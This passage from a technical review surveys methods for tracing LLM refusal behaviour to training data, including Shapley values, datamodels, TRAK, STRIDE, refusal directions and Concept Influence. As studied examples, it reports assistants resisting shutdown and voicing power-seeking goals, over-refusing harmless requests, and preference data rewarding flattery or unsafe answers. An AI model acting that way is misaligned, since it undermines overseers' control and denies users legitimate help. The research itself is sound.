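Every prediction is off by 0.15. More retraining would not help, because the regression already uses every possible subset. The error arises because A adds 0.6 without B and nothing with B, but the regression must give A a single weight. Any method that predicts a group's effect by adding up individual scores has this problem. An extra term for A and B together would fix it here, but covering every pair of safety prompts in Olmo 3's SFT data would take about 6 billion such terms.

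Because of the misfit, the datamodel predicts that removing A from the full set lowers v by 0.3, when v doesn't change. It correctly predicts a drop of 0.6 for removing both A and B. Leave-one-out scores correctly predict no change for removing A alone, but they also predict no change for removing the pair.

The weights match the Shapley values in this small example, but they would not for a larger group. The 500 near-identical demonstrations from earlier together added almost 60 points to the refusal rate, and how much one of them adds depends on how many of the others are in the training set.

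| Share of the other demonstrations present | Average effect of one demonstration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100% (leave-one-out) | 0.004 |
| 75% | 0.014 |
| 50% | 0.049 |
| 20% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.36 |
| Average over all shares (Shapley) | 0.12 |

A datamodel fitted on subsets containing half the data would give each demonstration a weight of about 0.049 points. The 500 weights would add up to about 25 points, less than half of the 60 points gained from the demonstrations. If each subset contained 10 percent of the data, the weights would add up to about 180 points. Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels on subsets of several sizes, from 10 to 75 percent of the data, and found that the most useful size varied by setting.

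The main datamodels experiments used 300,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. On new random halves, the datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual results. The predictions also correlated with the results for subsets not drawn at random. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images (0.4 percent of the data) was enough to make the model misclassify the image.

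The close fit is consistent with the worked example, because a random half of a large dataset almost always includes about half of any group of duplicates. A straight line can fit well within that narrow range, but it is less reliable for a training set that contains all of the duplicates or none of them.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this kind of prediction into a test that works for almost any attribution method:

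1. Draw random subsets of the training data, typically half of it each time.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure the target function for a query.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between these sums and the measured results.

The average correlation over many queries is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), now the usual measure of how well attributions predict the results of retraining on subsets. A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order. *LoRIF* used LDS to compare EK-FAC, LoGra and TrackStar on GPT-2 small. Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 subsets to average out the randomness of training.

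On the eight subsets of the worked example, the Shapley values have an LDS of 0.81, and the leave-one-out scores have an LDS of 0.57. The LDS of the Shapley values is below 1 partly because they rank the pair A and B above the pair A and C, even though A and C produce more refusals.

The LDS has two weaknesses for work on refusals. First, it measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. Doubling every attribution score leaves it unchanged, so a high LDS doesn't show that the predicted effects are the right size. Second, it tests predictions only on random subsets of the training data. If the data contains 500 similar refusals, a random half will nearly always include between 220 and 280 of them, so the test never covers a model trained on none. A method could therefore score well and still be wrong about the effect of deleting the whole group.

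### Sampling and the Banzhaf value

Computing exact Shapley values requires training a model on every subset of the examples. That is manageable for three examples, but the number of subsets of Olmo 3's safety prompts has more than 33,000 digits. Datamodels require training on only a sample of the subsets, but the sample has to be large. Ilyas and colleagues could train 300,000 models because each took 17 seconds on a single chip.

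Ghorbani and Zou estimate Shapley values by sampling orders instead of trying them all. For each sampled order, they add examples one at a time, retraining after each, and stop once v is close to its value for the full dataset. The remaining examples get zero for that order. In the order A, C, B, they would stop after C, because v has reached 0.8. They used these estimates to search for mislabeled examples with three models, and had to inspect fewer examples than with leave-one-out scores. On two of the three models, leave-one-out did no better than random inspection.

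Each order can still take many training runs, and the models in these experiments were small, such as a logistic regression on 1,000 patients. Ghorbani and Zou also valued 22 health centers instead of their thousands of individual patients. It would make sense to group refusal demonstrations too, treating each set of similar ones as one player.

Randomness in training can hide a leave-one-out effect, and it can also make Shapley values unreliable. Wang and Jia computed both scores for 20 CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out scores and 0.038 for Shapley values, so both rankings were almost entirely noise.

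Wang and Jia recommend the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset the same weight:

Banzhaf value of z = average of v(S ∪ {z}) − v(S) over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets S without z

The Banzhaf value's rank correlation between runs was 0.856. Shapley values are noisier because they give heavy weight to the few subsets that are very small or very large, so an error in a model trained on one of them matters more. The Banzhaf value also takes less compute to estimate. One trains models on random subsets, then subtracts the average v of the models trained without z from the average v of those trained with it. Every model is used to estimate every example's value, which reduces the number of models needed by a factor of about n.

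For A, B and C, the Banzhaf values are again 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. But Banzhaf values don't always satisfy efficiency. Most subsets contain about half the data, so each of the 500 demonstrations would get about 0.049 points, as with a datamodel fitted on half-size subsets. A stable ranking can also be wrong. When Wang and Jia used the scores to find mislabeled examples, the Banzhaf value did best on 6 of 13 datasets. On a fraud dataset, its F1 was 0.47, compared with 0.65 for the Shapley value.

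### Shapley values from a single training run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduces In-Run Data Shapley, which avoids retraining. It treats each training step as a separate game. The players are the examples in that batch, and the payoff is how much the step reduces the loss on a query, such as the pipe-bomb refusal. For a small step, an example's value is approximately the same gradient dot product that TracIn uses, and the method adds up these values over every step of the run. Under this approximation, each example's contribution to a step is independent of the others, so the method doesn't need to average over subsets. A second version uses the Hessian to account for overlap between examples in the same batch. On GPT-2, the error in predicting the effect of one step was under 10 percent for the first version and under 4 percent for the second.

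With enough memory, the first version adds almost no time to training. Wang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2's pretraining on the Pile, a public text collection that its creators had already filtered several times. About 16 percent of the data had negative values, and removing it made the model learn faster.

The method saves compute by changing the counterfactual, measuring each step from the parameters that training on all the data had produced by then. If A and B appear in different batches, the model learns to refuse from whichever comes first, and that example gets most of the credit even though the other would have had the same effect. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage because the values describe one particular model, while retraining describes an average over many. But the values can't show whether that model would still have refused if A had been left out of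 training.

The method also has practical limits. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes that the queries must be available before training starts. An auditor who notices a strange refusal after a model's release would have to repeat the training run or use saved checkpoints. According to *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026), the original method is specific to plain gradient descent and doesn't carry over directly to Adam.

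### TRAK and STRIDE

TRAK needs only a handful of retrained models because it extracts more from each one. It has five steps:

1. Replace the trained network with a linear approximation around its final parameters.
2. Shorten the gradients by random projection, as LoGra and TrackStar do.
3. Score each example with a formula that estimates leave-one-out effects in logistic regression.
4. Average the results over models trained on different random subsets.
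5. Shrink all the scores toward zero, so that the smallest become exactly zero.

For a single model, the third step is close to an influence function with the Gauss-Newton Hessian. This step multiplies each score by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so an example the model has already learned well gets a score near zero. The fourth step helps with duplicates, since some of the subsets contain A without B.

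On image classifiers and on BERT, an early language model, Park and colleagues found that TRAK had about the same LDS as datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. But TRAK relies on the linear approximation in its first step, which datamodels don't need. It also needs a handful of training runs, which is still a lot for a large model. Park and colleagues' experiment in tracing facts used a language model with 300 million parameters.

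In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) imitate retraining with a method that takes less compute. They assign the training examples to many overlapping subsets. For each subset, they train a small add-on that adjusts the frozen model's output using its internal activations. The add-on should make the model better at predicting the examples in that subset and leave its other predictions unchanged. To trace a query, they apply each add-on in turn and record how much the loss on the query changes. They then use a regression with the same kind of penalty as in datamodels to turn these changes into a score for each example.

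Dagli and colleagues' largest setting had 1,000 subsets and about 11.4 million training examples. A regression can recover that many scores from 1,000 measurements only if almost all the scores are zero. By their theory, the number of subsets should grow with k·log(n/k), where n is the number of training examples and k is the number that matter. For k = 50 this comes to 617, within the 1,000 available, but for 500 refusal demonstrations that matter equally, it comes to about 5,000. STRIDE may therefore have difficulty tracing a refusal that the model learned from many similar examples.

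The add-ons are trained without any retrained models, so a test is needed to show how well they imitate retraining. Dagli and colleagues tested them on four language models that they had pretrained themselves, with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. STRIDE's LDS was between 0.16 and 0.18, higher than that of any other method they tried. On the largest model, STRIDE took 9.9 hours, compared with an estimated 52 for LoGra. Scores with correlations this low may help rank groups of documents, but they are weak evidence about any single document.

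### Has anyone computed these scores for refusals?

A short literature search found no study that computed Shapley values or fitted a datamodel for refusal or harmlessness. Some may exist, but the published evidence seems very thin. *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Large Language Models Using Transferred Shapley Values* (2023) scores fine-tuning examples by their effect on accuracy. *GradShield* (2026) comes closer, defining an example's score as the change in a model's safety when that example is left out of fine-tuning. It describes computing this score directly as infeasible and uses an approximation. Reddy and colleagues also trace losses of safety to training examples, but they use gradients.

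Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE on safety data by fine-tuning a 500-million-parameter model on SafeRLHF, a dataset of human judgments about safe and helpful answers. STRIDE had an LDS of 0.40, and AirRep, which learns to predict influence from text representations, scored 0.46. Both are much higher than the pretraining scores. But the target function was the loss on test examples, which doesn't measure whether the model refuses. The test also used only five subsets, so each correlation is based on five pairs of numbers. A simple measure of shared words scored 0.25, the same as LoGra, which suggests that much of what the gradients picked up was overlap in topic or wording.

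Another example shows the same risk. OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model, completed a sentence about humans trying to shut it down by saying that it would not be stopped. STRIDE traced this response to advice for federal contractors on preparing for a US government shutdown. Only retraining without that document could show whether it contributed anything beyond the word "shutdown".

The nearest thing to a Shapley analysis of safety training is Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*. They divided UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, into nine sources and computed a Shapley value for each. Nine sources have 511 nonempty combinations, which would normally mean 511 training runs. Tamine and colleagues needed only nine, one per source. They showed that if one trains on the sources one after another with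 DPO or a similar method, and each stage reaches its exact optimum, the effects of the sources on the log-probability of a response simply add up:

log p(response | sources in S) = log p₀ + sum over sources i in S of [log pᵢ − log p₀] + a constant for each prompt

where p₀ is the probability under the original model and pᵢ under the model trained only on source i. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so they compared the formula with models actually trained on three, six or nine sources in turn. The errors were at most twice the variation between repeated runs of the same training.

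They measured v with three reward models, which score the general quality of an answer. Two collections of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and UltraChat, stood out under one of the three. Most sources derived from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, had values near zero. Replacing the reward models with a measure of refusal would require no further training, because the same nine models could be reused.

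The result would still be coarse. The sources differ in where their prompts came from, so a single source can mix refusals with answers about cooking or algebra. The formula also can only select from answers written in advance, so a Shapley value for refusal would depend on whether those answers included any refusals.

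## How is refusal turned into a quantity that can be attributed?

Every attribution method needs a target function. Refusal has several reasonable ones, and they can give the same training example very different scores. Data Shapley and datamodels can use the refusal rate, because they only require counting refusals in retrained models. Gradient-based methods can't use a yes-or-no label for refusal. If a model always picks its most likely next token, a tiny change in the parameters almost always leaves the reply unchanged, so the label's gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

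These methods need a number that changes smoothly with the parameters. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, uses the difference in log-probability between paired sentences. For the pipe-bomb request, x, the main candidates are:

| Target function | What one computes |
|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | log p("I can't" given x) |
| Whole refusal | log p(r given x), where r is a complete refusal |
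| Contrast | log p(r given x) − log p(c given x), where c is a compliant answer |
| Judge-weighted samples | Sum over sampled replies of (judge's score − average score) · log p(reply given x) |
| Direction in activations | v · a(x), where a(x) is the model's internal state on x and v is a direction associated with refusal |

### A phrase or a whole reply

Habibi and colleagues measured refusal with the phrase "I can't", which is only three tokens long. In 11,000 labeled replies from their Llama model, the phrase covered about 88 percent of the refusals. Its log-probability separated refusals from other replies less well. Given one of each, it was higher for the refusal about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

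Under this target, a training example that teaches the model to decline by changing the subject would score too low, and an example in which an assistant can't check train times would probably score too high. The phrase also has to match the way the model refuses. GPT-4o's stock refusal, for example, opens with "I'm sorry".

For models that reason before answering, the probability of "I can't" directly after the prompt could miss much of the decision whether to refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sampled several chains of thought for each prompt and several replies for each chain. In all four models tested, replies that followed the same chain varied much less in how far they complied than replies that followed different chains, so much of the decision happens in the chain of thought.

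Grosse and colleagues used the log-probability of the whole reply, including the explanation as well as the opening. But that log-probability is a sum over tokens, and most tokens in a refusal have little to do with the decision to refuse. If the refusal mentions a crisis hotline, every training text about hotlines can gain influence.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) illustrates the problem using a reply in which an assistant describes its objective. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the top passages under both EK-FAC and the Bayesian method mostly shared tokens with the reply. However, there were only 400 candidate passages, and they may not have included any that were more relevant.

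Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated form from content more carefully. They rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, multiple choice and structured data, and compared the gradients of the resulting 35 datasets. Gradient similarity was about 0.4, after correction for noise, between different benchmarks with the same kind of answer, and near zero between versions of the same benchmark with different kinds of answer.

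These were question-answering tasks, and the study measured gradient similarity without the Hessian, so the numbers may not carry over to refusals. If the pattern does carry over, a short apologetic refusal will mostly match other short apologetic replies. Those matches may be acceptable to someone who wants to know where the model got its manner of refusing, but they do little to explain why the model treats pipe bombs as dangerous.

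### Subtracting the compliant answer

One remedy is to compare the refusal with a compliant answer to the same request. An attribution score is linear in the target function, so the score for this comparison is the refusal's score minus the compliant answer's score. Anything that supports both answers equally cancels out.

Suppose we ignore curvature and each gradient points in the direction that makes a reply more likely. Each gradient has two coordinates, the first for fluent assistant prose and the second for refusing rather than complying. The refusal has gradient (3, 1) and the compliant answer has (3, −1). Example P, a well-written recipe, has gradient (2, 0), and example Q, a refusal, has (0.5, 1).

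| Training example | Score for the refusal | Score for the compliant answer | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, recipe | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Q, refusal | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

When the target is the refusal alone, the recipe looks more than twice as important as the refusal demonstration, but its attribution score is zero when the target is the contrast.

*Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022) introduced this kind of subtraction to trace errors in generated text, contrasting the model's wrong output with a human correction. The problem it addresses persists. Sindlinger and colleagues found that examples ranked highly by influence functions are relevant on average but don't always have the property under study. A high score can come from some other feature the example shares with the query.

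The contrast can also be limited to the start of the reply, where the model begins either to refuse or to give a harmful answer. Reddy and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Luxi He and others, that subtracts the gradient of a refusal from that of a harmful answer, using only the first ten tokens. Reddy and colleagues use complete unsafe responses instead, because a cutoff can discard relevant text.

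A contrast depends on the compliant answer someone chose to write. If c is a long set of instructions, training on short answers will make c less likely and raise the contrast, even if the model becomes no more inclined to refuse. Judge-weighted samples avoid this by using the model's own replies, as Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) do in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. If the judge gives 1 to a refusal and 0 to anything else, the weighted gradient is on average proportional to the gradient of the refusal rate, which is the quantity of interest. However, this method introduces sampling noise and is affected by the judge's mistakes.

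### The refusal direction

The last candidate needs no reply text at all. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, its activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then took the difference:

v = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

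They did this for 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the component along v from the activations at every layer largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding v made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports that different kinds of noncompliance have related but distinct directions. This complicates the earlier view of refusal as a one-dimensional quantity, which would be very convenient for attribution. The researchers computed separate directions for 11 kinds of noncompliance, including refusals of harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and incomplete questions. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between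 directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

Adding almost any of the directions still made the models refuse nearly every request, harmful or not. The directions differed mainly in how they made the models refuse. For instance, a direction from requests that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it isn't human. Removing directions was more revealing. Without the safety direction, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests in the other categories.

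Joad and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks activations into more interpretable features. They found a core set of features common to many kinds of refusal and many other features specific to one or a few kinds. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that removing features aligned with one category's direction selectively reduces refusals in that category. A target built on the safety direction alone would therefore underestimate the influence of an example that teaches a model to decline requests when it lacks the necessary tool.

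Arditi and colleagues defined v by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so v could partly track the recognition of harm rather than the decision to refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found the two nearly unrelated in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, with a cosine similarity of 0.16. Across the four models the study examined, refusal depended on harm in two and on broader moral content in another, while the fourth was unclear.

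For over-refusal, the safety direction may be the wrong target. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) removed this direction, which cut refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 percent. But the activations for requests the model needlessly refused were mixed in with those for requests it answered, so the direction hardly distinguishes the two.

### Concept Influence

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, put a direction of this kind into the influence formula. The vector v can be an SAE feature or a probe, a direction that tracks a concept or behavior. The target function is how strongly the activations point along it:

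f(x) = v · a(x), and score = −∇f·H⁻¹·∇ℓ

A test prompt is still needed to produce the activations, but the exact wording of the reply no longer defines the behavior.

The main illustration of Concept Influence uses a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on misaligned opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon and mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this reply to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil", traced it to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The second result looks much better, but it covers only one reply, and a direction for "evil" was likely to favor evil-sounding data anyway.

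The retraining tests are stronger evidence. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was ordinary, and the other half contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in math. The researchers removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and had a language model judge how evil the answers were. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. In the insecure-code case, training on everything gave an evil score of about 1 percent, while training on a small high-scoring subset gave about 10 percent. None of these experiments used refusal as the concept.

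Concept Influence is as slow as an ordinary influence function, but it leads to much faster methods. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the activations on x with respect to the parameters, and let g be the gradient of the loss on a training example z with respect to its activations. By the chain rule, ∇f = J(x)ᵀv and ∇ℓ = J(z)ᵀg, so

score = −v · J(x)·H⁻¹·J(z)ᵀ · g

Now replace everything between v and g with the identity matrix. What remains is −v·g. The vector −g is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training response more likely. One can estimate it by comparing the activations on the training response with those on the model's own response to the same prompt:

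projection difference = v · [a(training response) − a(model's response)]

Dropping the second term saves the time needed to generate a response, and leaves a simple probe score:

vector filter = v · a(training response)

Kowal and colleagues call these first-order approximations of Concept Influence because they leave out the curvature. The name slightly overstates what the derivation establishes, since nothing in it limits the error from replacing the J matrices. Only experiments can show how good the approximations are.

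The last step matters especially for refusals. Suppose the training response to the pipe-bomb request scores 5 along v, and the model already gives a refusal that scores 4.8. For a fraud request that the model currently answers, the training refusal scores 3 and the model's own reply scores −1. The vector filter ranks the pipe-bomb example higher (5 versus 3), while the projection difference ranks the fraud example higher (4 versus 0.2). The second ranking is more sensible because the model has much more to learn from the fraud example.

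| Method | Time for 1,000 training examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The 20-fold speedup in the paper is for the vector filter. These times exclude preparing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger.

The vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples among the math mistakes, which look nothing like evil advice. It was the best method on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations. Training on the 5 percent of the data it rated safest gave an evil score of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the full dataset, and the model followed instructions equally well.

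Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend gradients when the training data look very different from the behavior, and probes when the two are similar. This suggests that a probe should be adequate for finding refusal demonstrations but riskier for finding ordinary-looking data that weakens refusals. Other researchers have nonetheless used activation directions on preference data. Goodfire did so on OLMo 2 in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, used them to predict how DPO would change Olmo 3's values before any training, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

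### Tracing a single component

A target function can also describe one small part of a model. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) choose a component, such as a neuron, an SAE feature or an attention head. They write a function that measures how well the component performs its role, then apply the influence formula to that component's parameters alone.

They tested this on induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. In four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, they skipped the highest-scoring training examples, at most 10 percent of the total, during the period when these heads form. The heads then formed later or more weakly. Duplicating the same examples made the heads form faster, while deleting or duplicating random examples had little effect. Many of the top examples were repetitive text such as XML, LaTeX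 and strings of nonsense.

But the heads eventually reached about the same strength either way, and they kept developing even when Chen and colleagues masked 95 percent of the examples in that period. The high-scoring examples changed how fast the heads formed, but the ability came from the data as a whole. If refusal develops in a similar way, its highest-scoring examples would be poor candidates for the source of the behavior.

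The method also needs a known component to start from. Researchers understand induction heads well, but nobody has identified a comparable part of a model that produces refusals.

### Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution

Habibi and colleagues work around this by building a simple model of refusal and tracing changes in that. They trained an SAE on layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where adding or removing the refusal direction had the clearest effect. Of its 12,288 features, they kept the 75 whose average activation differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. They then used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, to predict refusal from these features:

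W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Each row of X holds the 75 feature activations for one prompt, Y holds the log-probabilities of "I can't", and λ sets the size of the penalty. The 75 weights in W are the "symbolic policy", a rough summary of how each feature relates to refusal.

To score a training example, they take one training step on it, measure X and Y again, and calculate how W would change. The change has two pathways. The example may alter how the model represents the prompts (ΔX), or how likely the model is to refuse them (ΔY):

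ΔW ≈ effect of ΔX + effect of ΔY

With one feature, one prompt and no penalty, the weight is Y/X. If X = 2 and Y = −4, the weight is −2. A training step that raises Y to −3 changes the weight to −1.5. A step that raises X to 2.5 and leaves Y alone changes it to −1.6. Both changes look like a shift toward refusal, but only the first makes the model more likely to refuse, so it is important to look at the two pathways separately.

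Habibi and colleagues scored their 100 refusals and 100 helpful answers in this way. For a feature related to religious and ethnic groups, the two sets changed the activations about equally, but the refusals raised the probability of "I can't" more. The refusals had an advantage because the researchers had added "I can't provide this." to the start of each one to match the target function.

One pair has the prompt "Compose a story about murdering a warthog" and a refusal as its response. These are some of the weights it shifted:

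| Feature | Change in weight | Standard deviations from the average pair |
|---|---|---|
| Violent or sadistic scenes | +0.298 | +2.9 |
| Religious and ethnic groups | +0.532 | +2.0 |
| Creative editing and trivia | +0.361 | +2.0 |
| Trivia and productivity questions | +0.944 | +1.8 |
| Copyright permission | −0.126 | +1.9 |

The violence feature ranks first only relative to how other pairs changed its weight. In absolute terms, this pair moved the weight for trivia and productivity questions three times as far toward refusal as the violence weight. It moved the copyright weight toward compliance, though less than most pairs did. If such shifts carry over to actual replies, they could be one way that refusal training causes over-refusal. But these are changes in regression weights, and Habibi and colleagues did not check whether this pair made the model refuse trivia questions.

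The regression is a weak model of refusal. On a mix of new harmful and harmless prompts, it classified 69.6 percent correctly, while always predicting compliance would have scored 68.0 percent. It beat the baseline by more on an evenly balanced set of new harmful prompts, scoring 63.9 percent against 50 percent. Any effect a training example has on refusal through something outside the 75 features is not counted.

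The weights are also hard to interpret. Most of the largest are negative, even for features that detect harmful content, and Habibi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model often fails to refuse such requests. But many weights would have to be negative anyway, because log-probabilities are never positive, SAE activations are never negative, and the regression has no intercept. Separate evidence supports their interpretation for the feature about religious and ethnic groups, since the model refused only 32 percent of the prompts that activated it most, compared with 43 percent overall.

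The values of Y are also hard to reconcile with another figure in the paper. The cutoff between refusing and complying is about −28, a probability below one in a trillion. The paper's explanation is that "I can't" is improbable even when the model refuses, but according to the same paper, the phrase has an average probability of 63 percent on harmful prompts.

Habibi and colleagues also used the scores to clean up the training data. An automatic rule flagged 86 of the 200 pairs. Separately, human reviewers looked at the features that refusal pairs had shifted and marked 34 pairs as misdirected. The table shows the results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The refusal counts are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

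| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| Without the automatically flagged pairs | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Without the 34 reviewed pairs | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

The human-reviewed version gained 4.5 points over training on all 200 pairs, which amounts to nine prompts out of 200. On a larger test based on the probability of "I can't", the gain was 2.4 points. Accuracy stayed slightly below that of the original model, which refused far fewer harmful prompts but almost no harmless ones.

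All 34 removed pairs were refusals, so the training set went from 100 refusals and 100 helpful answers to 66 refusals and 100 helpful answers. That change alone could explain why the model refused fewer harmless prompts. Removing 34 refusals at random would show whether the choice of pairs mattered, but Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not run that comparison. The results also come from a single random seed, and some prompts used to select the pairs may also appear in the test.

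## Which training examples teach a model to be harmless?

Grosse and colleagues were the first to search for such examples in a large language model. Before their 2023 paper, the largest network anyone had scored with influence functions was an image model with 300 million parameters. They studied three replies in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant talked like a misaligned AI. In one, it objected to being shut down. In another, a user asked it to plan paperclip production "like a superintelligent goal-directed agent", and it proposed defending the factory against attempts to stop it. In the third, it said its goals were to gain power and resources and to defend itself against humans.

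The table shows one of the highest-scoring pretraining passages for each reply.

| Reply | Model with 810 million parameters | Model with 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to shutdown | News of a governing coalition with "no right to continue existing" | A man dying of thirst in a desert faces a snake |
| Plans paperclip production | The word "paper" repeated hundreds of times | An article on machines that might hide their abilities until humans can't interfere |
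| Wants power and resources | Advice on hacking Minecraft servers, with a line about gathering resources and surviving | An essay on a robot that disables its own off switch so it can fetch coffee |

The smaller model's passages share little more than words with the replies, while the larger model's share a theme. The theme was clearest when Grosse and colleagues scored only the middle third of the layers. Scores from the top and bottom thirds were again higher for passages with matching phrases.

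Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions from its training text. They found no near-copies of its replies. This is some evidence that the replies weren't copied, because the same kind of search did find the exact text of six famous passages, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*. Another possible explanation is that the model reasoned that an agent with a goal would resist shutdown. If so, texts about complex plans might appear near the top of the list, but none did. Grosse and colleagues call this weak evidence against that explanation, since a general ability to plan could come from so many texts that no single one stands out.

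An essay that explains why a robot would disable its off switch teaches the reasoning as well as the role, so its high score is consistent with either explanation. The scores also don't account for fine-tuning, even though the replies came from a fine-tuned assistant. Nobody retrained the model without these passages to see whether it would accept being shut down.

The scores were also surprisingly sensitive to word order. Grosse and colleagues wrote artificial training texts about Zorald Pfaff, the first president of an invented country. Texts that named the office before the man strongly influenced the model's completion of "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". When the name came first, the influence fell to the level produced by the name alone. A news story that quotes a refusal and then describes the request might get a low score for the same reason, regardless of what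 the model learned from it.

Later methods such as TrackStar reduced the computation needed to search pretraining data, but they have not settled the shutdown question. For a similar reply, STRIDE returned a document about US government shutdowns. Much of the work since 2023 has instead examined later training stages, where the datasets are small enough to change and train on again.

### Preference labels and the reward model

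Many developers use preference data to train a reward model, which gives each response a number r, and then train the chat model to earn high rewards. The loss on one preference pair is

loss = −log σ(m), where m = r(better response) − r(worse response)

and σ converts the margin m into a probability. The gradient is

∇loss = −(1 − σ(m)) · ∇m

If the reward model ranks the pair correctly by a margin of 4, the factor 1 − σ(m) is 0.018. If it ranks the pair incorrectly by 4, the factor is 0.982, about 55 times as large. A mislabeled pair that contradicts the rest of the data will therefore tend to have a large gradient, which should make it easier to find.

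In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on a reward model built from Llama-3-8B. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, and reversed 6.56 percent of the labels to favor longer responses in one experiment and 4.17 percent to favor flattering or overly agreeable responses in another. They then scored every pair by its influence on the reward model's loss on a separate set of well-labeled pairs.

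The scores distinguished a reversed pair from an untouched one about 80 percent of the time for length and 71 percent for flattery, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Simpler detectors, including one based on the reward model's confidence in each label, reached about 60 percent. The gradient's direction therefore seems to carry information that its size does not.

The scores also helped find errors in the original labels. Human reviewers checked the 100 labels scored as most damaging and judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. They judged 38 of the flagged labels correct, so deleting every label with a bad score would also remove many good ones.

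The method depends heavily on the well-labeled pairs. Fifty were enough, but when they came from a different dataset, the detection rate fell to 62 percent. For harmlessness, someone would have to decide which refusals are correct before scoring anything, and people disagree about that more than about whether an answer is too long. Min and colleagues did not use the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. They also measured only how a label affects the reward model, not how the reward model then affects the chat model.

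### What the labels reward

A preference label can accurately record what someone preferred and still teach a model to be unsafe. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied which preferences seven preference datasets contain. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired responses and used a language model to describe each resulting feature. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

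| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (percentage points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |

On LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between chatbots, refusal was the feature voters disliked most. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs where this feature was strongest and found correct refusals of toxic requests losing to unsafe answers. HH-RLHF rewards refusing illegal requests, so a developer who combines it with LMArena, as many do with preference datasets, would train a model on contradictory preferences about refusal. Training on HH-RLHF alone could still discourage honest abstention, because the dataset penalizes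 uncertainty.

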